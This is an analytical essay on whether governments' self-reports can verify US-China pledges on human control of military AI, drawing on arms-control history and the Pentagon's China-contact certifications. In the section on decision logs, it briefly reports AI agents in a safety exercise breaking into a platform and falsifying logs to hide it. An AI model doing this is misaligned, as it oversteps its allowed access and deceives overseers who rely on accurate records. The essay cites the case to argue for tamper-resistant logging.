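# Can self-reporting by governments verify compliance with bilateral AI arms commitments?

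## What a government's own report can and cannot prove

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states build, keep or use. Some are treaties, which are legally binding and sometimes provide for inspectors. Others are political pledges, which have no legal force and often leave each government to report on itself. The pledges that the United States and China made about military AI in 2024 and 2026 are political, and neither government has published a way to check them. If each government nonetheless reported every year that it had kept its word, how much would the other learn?

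A government's own report can probably prove very little about its compliance if nobody outside that government can check it. A self-report is a statement by a government or company about its own conduct that no outsider has checked. It puts a claim on record, but it does little to distinguish a government that keeps a restriction from one that breaks it and lies. This answer is provisional because self-reports have mattered a good deal in agreements where inspectors could follow them up, and because "report" and "verification" each cover several different things.

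### Three kinds of report

In a domestic report, a government tells its own legislature about its own conduct. One example is the Pentagon's yearly certification to Congress about its contacts with the Chinese military. This is also a self-certification, because a named official formally states whether the department broke a rule. Congress can learn from it whether American officials say they obeyed American law. Even a truthful certification is no evidence about China's conduct, because it does not cover what the Chinese military did.

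A government makes a declaration to the other party, or to an international body, under an agreement. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to hand over a database with the serial number and location of every missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* says each side also had to provide a full update every six months. A declaration bears on a rival's compliance because the rival wrote it, but the rival may also have reasons to distort it.

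Unlike a self-report, an assessment is one government's verdict on another's conduct, based on intelligence, declarations and other evidence, and it goes wrong for different reasons. The State Department writes one every year because Congress requires it. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the United States as the only government that publishes such verdicts. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing in 1987, describes one case in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. That year six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty capping the size of underground tests. President Reagan broke the tie and charged a "likely" violation. The agencies had underestimated how differently the ground at the Soviet and American test sites carries seismic waves. After American measurements at the Soviet site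 in 1988, President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. This is one participant's account, and Hafemeister thinks politics drove the original finding. Even so, the withdrawal shows that an assessment can be wrong and that access to the site helped to correct it.

Of these three, only declarations and assessments are evidence about a rival. A government may deserve credit for publishing a strict annual report to its own parliament, but that report is not a declaration to its rival.

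### What verification requires

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a Congressional Research Service briefing, distinguishes monitoring from verification, which people often treat as the same thing. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does. Verification is using that information, with other evidence, to judge whether the party keeps its commitment. Analysts have to interpret the information, and some ambiguity nearly always remains. Political leaders then decide whether the ambiguous activity amounts to a violation and whether it matters.

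How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that these figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

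A state can do much of its monitoring without the other side's cooperation, using national technical means: its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, most of which it would operate anyway. The American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s relied on these almost entirely. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's systems or hide weapons the treaties limited, though SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that states kept the right to block spying on anything the treaties did not cover. From the late 1980s the two sides added detailed data exchanges and inspections on each other's soil.

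Verifying a declaration means checking both its correctness, whether what the party declared is true, and its completeness, whether the party declared everything it should have. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder completeness can be to check. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had to establish that the country had disclosed all of a programme that no longer existed. South Africa granted the agency access to any place at any time, which the agency used to reconstruct the programme's past.

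The case of the Soviet SS-23 missile is less clear-cut. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s and destroyed them all under American inspection. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was scrapping SS-23s of its own. Hafemeister counts 72 that the Soviet Union had passed to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and had never declared. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. American negotiators had also avoided asking about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. Inspections of the declared missiles, however thorough, could not have revealed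 the undeclared ones.

The same division applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification of rules on large-scale AI into confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the developer claims, and ruling out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

No agreement can be verified perfectly, so governments need a standard for how much verification is enough. The usual American standard is "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator, told the Senate in 1988, when it was considering the INF Treaty, that if the other side exceeds the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States must detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator any benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that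 pose no immediate risk.

Nitze's definition allows small breaches to go undetected but requires that large ones be detected early. Even an honest yearly self-report can fail this test, because it may disclose a breach only after the violator has gained the advantage. The definition also assumes a limit clear enough to tell when a government has exceeded it. If a pledge's terms have no agreed definitions, two governments can honestly reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

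### Why an unchecked assurance carries little information

A statement is evidence only to the extent that its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false. A government that complies will report that it complies, and a violator will nearly always report the same thing, because admitting a violation invites the response it hopes to avoid.

Russia's denials that it had violated the INF Treaty could not show whether it was complying, because an innocent Russia would have denied it too. The United States concluded after 2010 that Russia was developing a banned missile, the 9M729. A former State Department official recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) raising the missile with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, without their ever acknowledging that it existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate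 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records repeated Russian denials of any violation.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst is initially 70% confident that a rival is complying. Compliant rivals report compliance 99% of the time, failing to do so only through error or excess caution, and violators report it 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such rivals, 693 of the 700 compliers and 285 of the 300 violators would report compliance. About 71% of those 978 reports would be true, so receiving one should raise the analyst's confidence by only about one percentage point.

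Now an inspector visits and finds nothing. The inspection catches 60% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no violation. About 658 of the 693 compliers would pass, as would 114 of the 285 violators, so belief in compliance rises to about 85%.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Likelihood if complying | Likelihood if violating | Belief in compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
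| None | | | 70% |
| Rival reports "compliant" | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Inspection finds nothing | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| Second inspection finds nothing | 95% | 40% | 93% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the inspections. Even if the rival had sent no report, one clean inspection would have raised belief to about 85%. The Senate committee that examined New START reasoned similarly, without the arithmetic, that repeated findings of "no problem" make it more likely that there is no problem. Inspectors who sample only a few missiles a year rely on clean results adding up in this way.

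The last row of the table assumes that the second visit had an independent chance of catching what the first one missed. If the violation is at a site the inspectors never see, a clean result is equally likely whether the rival complies or cheats, and belief stays at 71% however many visits they make. In the terms used above, those inspections test correctness but not completeness.

By the same arithmetic, a government might reasonably do without checks if its starting belief in the other side's compliance is already high. The Bush administration made roughly this case for the Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the United States and Russia agreed to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that merely wrote down reductions both had already announced. As Woolf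 explains, the treaty had no agreed definition of a countable warhead, so each side declared the number it chose to count and neither could confirm the other's figure. Confidence in the treaty therefore rested on a view of Russian motives, and the declarations added almost nothing. Relying on motives may have been sensible in 2002, but it is a poor model for a restriction that one side would gain by breaking.

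Governments still offer assurances without verification. In September 2025, for example, the Kremlin said it would observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

### What a self-report is still good for

Self-reports are most clearly useful as a baseline for other checks. Mayhew and colleagues describe regular exchange of data as the foundation of the verification system that negotiators built in the 1980s, with inspections and satellites then testing parts of that data. If a host has declared ten missiles at a base and an inspector finds twelve, the host must explain the discrepancy. Without the declaration, the inspector would have only a count. When Russia stopped sending the notifications that New START required, the State Department (2025) reported losing a principal source of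 information on how Russia was eliminating and converting its weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar starting point for AI, in which states report where their AI chips are and inspectors visit to confirm the reports.

Reporting also affects the government that does it. An official who has to sign a statement has a reason to find out what the agencies below have been doing, and legislators know whom to call if the statement proves false. This does not restrain a leadership that has decided to cheat, but it can help a government find violations that are accidents, or that one branch of the military committed without telling the foreign ministry. In the summer of 1988, the Soviet Union corrected errors in the data it had declared under the INF Treaty, which suggests that someone in Moscow was checking the figures.

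A government that makes a specific, written claim can face a greater penalty if someone exposes the claim as a lie. The Soviet Union had handed over a list of its SS-23 missiles, so when undeclared ones surfaced, the United States could point to the discrepancy, and it formally found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. The penalty was modest, however. The Bush administration told the Senate that it was not worth delaying the START treaty on long-range weapons until the last SS-23 was gone.

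A report of compliance is stronger evidence when violators fear exposure. Suppose that fear led only 60% of violators, instead of 95%, to report "compliant". The same report would then raise belief in compliance from 70% to 79%. Violators' fear of being caught comes mostly from inspections and intelligence, so better checking also makes the unchecked parts of a report more believable. The Senate committee made a related point about Nitze's definition, which it thought left out deterrence. In the committee's view, the most effective verification stops a party from cheating at all.

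### The trade-off between transparency and security

If checks are worth so much more than assurances, it is puzzling that states so often settle for assurances. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. One could secretly build a new weapon, and the other might respond by arming or attacking. The two can avoid those costs with a deal in which the first state refrains and the second rewards it with concessions. The deal survives only if cheating does not pay, which in slightly simplified notation requires

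δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint saving from avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the largest reward available. G is what the new weapon would gain the cheater compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of building it, and δ discounts future payoffs. The bracket on the left is the total chance that cheating is discovered, either because monitors detect it or because the finished weapon becomes known. The whole left side is the reward a cheater can expect to forfeit, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

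The more tempting a weapon is, the higher the level of transparency, τ, has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to meet it. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to reveal more, and Coe and Vaynman list voluntary reports, inspectors and overflights among the ways to do so. A report can raise τ if it gives the other side something to check, but a bare statement of compliance barely changes it.

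Openness also has an upper limit. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, and even a voluntary report can let readers infer things it leaves out. If the watching state learns too much, it gains more by exploiting the information than by honouring the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. A deal is possible only when the minimum openness it needs is below this limit. In their model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

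Iraq in the 1990s shows that a government's true report can fail to convince others. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and its claim to have no banned weapons was by then true. After its earlier false declarations, however, it could not make the claim convincing in any way that Saddam considered safe.

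Britain faced a milder version of this problem between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could easily count them. It resisted inspections of its land and air forces, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Later, in the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

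Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and the two explanations are hard to separate because both predict a long record of refusals. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have a strong case only because the inspections a government can safely accept are too weak to reassure them. That seems hasty as a general claim. Their better evidence comes from archives. In a 1951 CIA paper and British Admiralty papers from the early 1930s, officials weighed what inspectors would find against what their own side would give away.

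Armed forces also avoid checks on themselves. According to the U.S. Senate report, the American Joint Staff preferred during the START negotiations to cover sea-launched cruise missiles in a political arrangement outside the treaty, so that they would not be verified. In return, the United States accepted a similar arrangement for a Soviet bomber. A political pledge without verification can therefore be what both militaries wanted, and it is weak evidence of how far either side trusts the other.

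AI looks like a hard case on this account. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which complicates attempts to restrict only the military ones. Daley applies the point to data centres, where the same chips may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. A foreign monitor checking whether a state had kept to a limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work being run. That information could also show how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

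## The US–China pledges on military AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have announced three pledges on military AI since 2024, and the broadest has the least written documentation. The pledges mostly concern who makes a decision, which satellites and inspectors would find harder to observe than chips, data centres or weapons. The two governments have not agreed to limit any of these.

### What each government has put on record

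President Biden and President Xi Jinping made the earliest pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's summary of the meeting, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary contains the same point. The pledge required little new of Washington, because the Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. During 2024, American officials had urged China and Russia to match that commitment. China's agreement was new. The pledge is also narrow, since it leaves open how far AI may process the attack warnings on which a leader would base the decision.

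The September 2026 agreement set up talks. Beijing had confirmed in May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). They held a first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

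*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. The White House used "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's new name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council used "AI" and promised it "in" November. Neither text mentions weapons or military decisions. Before meeting Xi, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

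The difference in vocabulary matters because Washington announced as a joint decision what Beijing treated as an American preference. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

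That is a reason for caution about the third pledge, which rests mainly on an American official's description. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, all reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

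These wordings would permit different things. A requirement that a person take part in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target. If a person need only be involved in launching a "major" operation, a term Bessent did not define, a president who ordered a war would comply even if software then picked every target.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. Its official account is 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. It also reports this sentence among Xi's own remarks, not in the paragraph on what the two sides agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability".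 Xi had used similar words about human control at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), so the Shenzhen remark need not reflect a new commitment.

Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

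| Pledge | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major" actions | Xi calls for AI to remain under human control |

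Xi's general phrase is compatible with Bessent's specific ones, and China may prefer not to publish the specifics. But if the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they have no common text to consult, though the planned action plan could supply one.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in late November that the two governments had confirmed a round of the dialogue for the 27th (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but it is unclear whether they met. UDN names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders, and preparations run through the two countries' trade consultations. Neither official commands troops or buys weapons, so an annual exchange about human control of military AI would have to involve defence ministries, which have no announced part in the dialogue.

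The two militaries do hold talks on other subjects. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a meeting on 18–20 November at which officers reviewed a year's implementation of their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. This is probably the nearest existing model for a yearly review of an AI pledge. But it has an advantage that an AI review would lack, because both crews see it when a Chinese fighter passes too close to an American aircraft.

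### What a yearly report on human involvement could contain

If each government published an annual report stating that humans had remained involved in its military decisions, the report would probably begin with policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics, including that no human intervenes at any stage and that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. A weapon that chose its own targets but had an off switch would seem to fall outside that description. Both governments could therefore field weapons that attack without a person's approval and still truthfully report that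 they had followed their own policies.

The report might next list weapon reviews. Under the 2023 directive, senior Pentagon officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Congress, in its defence act for fiscal 2025, also required a yearly report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, so part of the American list exists as a domestic report. The number of systems that passed or failed would help a reader judge whether the review process was real, but it would reveal little about how troops later used a system or what a software update changed after approval.

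A military could publish more informative numbers from exercises, such as how often its operators rejected the software's recommendations and how long they took to decide. A rejection rate of zero over thousands of recommendations would suggest that the operators were approving them automatically. But the military chooses which exercise to report, and its operators may have much less time per target in a war than in training, perhaps one minute instead of ten.

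None of this would establish how much control people have over weapons in the field, because that can be a software setting. The same drone might wait for an operator to approve each attack, attack unless the operator objects within ten seconds, or attack anything in a given area that matches a description. The airframe, radio and control station could be identical in each case, and a technician could change the setting quickly. The factory sensor used under the INF Treaty relied on a physical difference between banned and permitted missiles, but a satellite image of a drone on a runway doesn't show which setting the drone uses.

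Even a correct report that the approval step was switched on would leave out what the operator knew, how much time they had, and whether they could realistically refuse. The number of systems to report on is also likely to grow. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

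### The Minab school strike

An American case shows how hard it is to establish human involvement, even without a foreign rival's secrecy. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which the American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

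Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

These statements could all be true. The system may have proposed a target from an old record without any software malfunction, and an officer may have approved it. A human would then have been involved, so the United States would have kept the pledge as Bessent worded it.

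The pace of the strikes does not show how much that officer decided. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all would have had little time to check anything, while 20 teams working in parallel would each have had nearly half an hour per target. To tell these situations apart, an outsider would need to know the staffing, the time spent on each target and what was on the screen. The Pentagon may have records of all this, in which case the obstacle is secrecy. Chinese and American analysts would face the same obstacle when reading the other government's annual reports.

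### What further checks would reveal

The simplest addition would be a shared definition of human control. It would make compliance reports specific enough to be false, though it would provide no information about either military. The governments might agree, for example, that a named person must approve every attack that could kill someone, after seeing the evidence for the target and with the power to cancel. A leaked video or a defector's account could then contradict a report of compliance. The dialogue might be a place to start. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Each military has a reason to resist, since a precise definition would show it which of its own weapons do not comply.

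Incident notification is the only addition the two governments have accepted in principle, and they have not said publicly what it covers. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would have to give. Three specialists offered suggestions to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished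 accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly be told about anything involving nuclear command systems.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It was fairly clear when they had to do so, because nuclear accidents are rare and distinctive. A similar duty for military AI would be less clear, because software fails constantly and most failures look alike from outside.

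A notification is better evidence than an assurance. A government gains little by inventing an embarrassing accident, so an admission is usually credible. A year without notifications is much weaker evidence, because it could mean either that there were no accidents or that nobody reported them. Most of the notification triggers under discussion also involve harm that crosses a border. If a Chinese drone attacked a target without approval during an exercise in the Gobi Desert, no foreigner would be hurt and Beijing might see no reason to notify Washington.

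Preserved decision logs would bear most directly on the substance of the Shenzhen understanding. For each attack, the system would record what the software recommended, what the operator saw, who approved it and after how many seconds. Investigators could then reconstruct the decision behind a strike like Minab. A rival who could read a random sample of the logs could also draw inferences about the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military lets software attack without approval in 2% of engagements. An inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen records would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one such attack. If the military keeps those engagements out of the archive, the chance is zero, because the logs would be correct but incomplete, like the Soviet list of SS-23 missiles.

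Few armed forces would let a rival read such records, because they would reveal how those forces find targets and how fast they act. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would keep its own records and give an outside body only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the contents. The outside body could learn nothing about the strike from the code, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. In a dispute, the state could release that one record and show that nobody had changed it since.

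The method cannot show that the record was accurate when it was made. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A military would have to ensure that the software being recorded could not tamper with the recorder.

Demonstrations would reveal less. Chinese officers could watch an American operator receive a recommendation, examine it and reject it, and Americans could watch the same in China. The visitors would learn that an approval step exists and roughly how it works, which would help them interpret later reports and incidents. But the host would choose the unit and the software version, and could change the settings after the visit. Visits might be most useful for working out a definition of "control", since officers looking at the same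 screen would soon find out whether they mean the same thing by it.

A military hotline for AI, which Sisson and Jiang proposed in work connected with a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, would serve a different purpose. If a drone fired on a ship, the drone's owner could say within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack. The other side could not verify this at once, but could watch whether the drone turned back and whether other forces were moving. A hotline also requires someone to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the AI channel's usefulness depends on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

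Of these additions, only decision logs would give direct evidence of how much a person decided in a particular attack, and they are the addition militaries are least likely to share.

### Whether the pledges are worth having

Supporters value the pledges as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary contacts or exchanges of information meant to reduce misunderstanding, without enforcement. They mostly do not claim that anyone can verify the pledges. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said dialogue could serve this purpose and help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. McGuire also thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. On this view, a yearly report would be worth writing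 even if nobody could check it, because officials would have to discuss what they mean by human control before a crisis.

Sceptics object that such pledges bind only Washington. An American breach is more likely than a Chinese one to become public, because China's military faces no scrutiny comparable to that from Congress, the courts, journalists or disaffected employees. Within months of Minab, American officials were talking to the press about their own side's mistakes. The United States may also turn its promises into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, though neither has passed. The same promise could therefore constrain American commanders but not Chinese ones. The disputed record of the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft lends this worry some support.

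The asymmetry currently puts the United States at very little disadvantage. Bessent's wording is so loose that the American military could comply without changing anything it does, and the nuclear pledge repeated existing American policy. A strict definition of human control would make the pledge more meaningful, as supporters want, but it would also restrict the United States more than China, because American breaches are more likely to come to light. The case for a strict pledge therefore depends on being able to check Chinese conduct. For now, the main argument for a loose pledge is that it keeps the two governments talking.

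Neither government has shown much interest in anything stricter. In February 2026, the United States and China did not endorse a non-binding declaration of 20 principles at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and a mild form of self-reporting, in which countries would share information about national oversight where security allowed.

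## The Pentagon's yearly certification of its contacts with the Chinese military

Neither government has promised a yearly report on its military AI, but the Pentagon has had to produce a comparable one on its contacts with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In October 1999 the U.S. Congress limited what American forces could show the PLA and told the Secretary of Defense to certify each year whether any contact had broken the limit (Section 1201 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2000). The rule's history is a favourable test of self-certification because Congress, unlike a foreign rival, can summon the certifier to a hearing and cut the department's budget.

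### What Congress asked for

Under Section 1201, the Secretary may not authorize a military exchange with the PLA that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas. Seven of them concern how American forces operate: force projection, nuclear operations, advanced combined-arms and joint combat, advanced logistics, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, and joint warfighting experiments or other work on "a transformation in warfare". The other five are defences against chemical and biological weapons, arms sales and technology transfers, classified or restricted information, access to the department's laboratories, and "other advanced capabilities". The section exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises.

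By 31 December each year, the Secretary had to certify in writing to the armed services committees of both houses whether any contact that year had violated the ban. A separate report, due each 31 March, had to summarise the contacts, the topics discussed and the questions Chinese participants asked. This gave legislators some information for checking the certification.

In *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service study, Kan (2011) described the certificate as covering contacts that the Secretary of Defense had authorized. If a colonel showed visitors a restricted system without permission, the Secretary could arguably still certify that no violation had occurred, because the ban applies to the Secretary's own approvals.

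Congress had reasons to think that American hosts were being careless. *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* (Wortzel, 1999) draws on Wortzel's time as a military attaché in China and at the U.S. Army War College. He had seen American officers explain to Chinese air force personnel how to coordinate civilian air traffic with low-level bombing and air refuelling. In 1988 an American general gave the PLA a computer simulation of battlefield command, over the objections of American diplomats, and by 1999 a Chinese command college was using it to train future division commanders. Wortzel was a critic of the exchanges and wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, but he described specific incidents, and the ban was a sensible response to them.

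### The reports Congress received

An earlier request had already shown how much this kind of reporting depended on the Pentagon's own judgement. In 1996 a House committee asked for a "full accounting" of all the department's dealings with the Chinese government and military from 1994 to 1996, including any sharing of technology, and of its plans for the next two years. The committee wanted classified and unclassified versions by 1 February 1997. The Pentagon sent only an unclassified report, on 21 February. It explained that the report was comprehensive and that none of the contacts had involved releasing classified material or sharing technology.

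The explanation may have been true, but it did not fully answer the request. A secret version could have contained more than secrets given to China, such as American intelligence on what the visitors were trying to learn. The same department had also written the public version and judged it complete, and the committee had no independent way to check that judgment.

The first report under the 1999 law was a history of contacts since 1993. In an internal memo, *Congressional Report on Past Military-to-Military Contacts with the People's Republic of China*, Department of Defense officials asked the Secretary to sign the letters sending the report to Congress. They acknowledged that the data was "incomplete" because documents were often unavailable. Officials had also decided to leave out policy discussions and talking points, and they added a small classified annex.

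Congress had asked whether Chinese officers had seen classified material. The Pentagon replied that its policy was to conduct all exchanges at the unclassified level, so it had no data to report. That reply did not establish whether anyone had departed from the policy, which was what Congress was asking.

The reports were also usually late. The dates below are for the reports on contacts, not the certificates, and come mostly from the late 2014 edition of Kan's Congressional Research Service study, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

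| Report due | Submitted | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2000 | January 2001 | Unclassified, with a small classified annex |
| 31 March 2001 | 8 June 2001 | Unclassified |
| 31 March 2002 | May 2002 | "Confidential" |
| 31 March 2003 | May 2003 | "Confidential" |
| 31 March 2004 and 2005 | May 2005 | "Confidential", covering both 2003 and 2004 |
| 31 March 2006 | July 2006 | Unclassified |
| 31 March 2007 | June 2007 | Unclassified |
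| 31 March 2008 | March 2008 | Unclassified |
| 31 March 2009 | 31 March 2009 | Unclassified |

The public therefore had no report on four years of contacts. The last two reports in the table were submitted on time and made public, so the Pentagon could evidently meet the deadline. In October 2009 Congress merged the report into the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, due each 1 March. The merged report was late every year from 2010 to 2014, by more than five months in both 2010 and 2011.

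The Pentagon blamed the delays on coordination with other agencies, but some legislators suspected diplomatic motives. In July 2010 five senators said that a draft had been ready for months and asked for an assurance that White House appointees were not altering it to avoid angering China. The 2012 report came out a week after China's defence minister left the United States, and the 2014 report followed a visit by the PLA's chief of staff. This timing suggests that diplomacy may have affected the release dates, but the reports were late every year, so some could have come out around a visit by coincidence.

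Section 1201 contains no penalty for lateness, although Congress had written one into its defence act for fiscal 1997. That act barred the Pentagon from spending anything on a joint US–Chinese commission, meant to promote economic and technical cooperation in converting defence industries, until 15 days after legislators had received the first report on it. By then Defense Secretary William Perry had shut the commission down because of the controversy over it.

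### The visit to Joint Forces Command

In December 2001 two of the law's initiators, Senator Bob Smith and Representative Dana Rohrabacher, wrote to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. They accused the previous administration of a "violation" for letting the PLA visit Joint Forces Command in August 2000. The command ran the American military's joint warfighting experiments, which are one of the law's 12 areas.

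The visit therefore came close to what was banned, but whether it violated the ban depends on what the visitors saw. An hour of slides on how the command was organised would probably have been harmless, but watching an experiment would not. The Department of Defense's public report on that year's contacts, *Military-to-Military Exchanges with the People's Liberation Army*, does not settle the question. It lists 34 events by title and date but does not mention Joint Forces Command. Two of the listed Chinese delegations were in the United States in August, one from the PLA's medical department and one led by the president of its Academy of Military Science. The list does not include the bases they visited.

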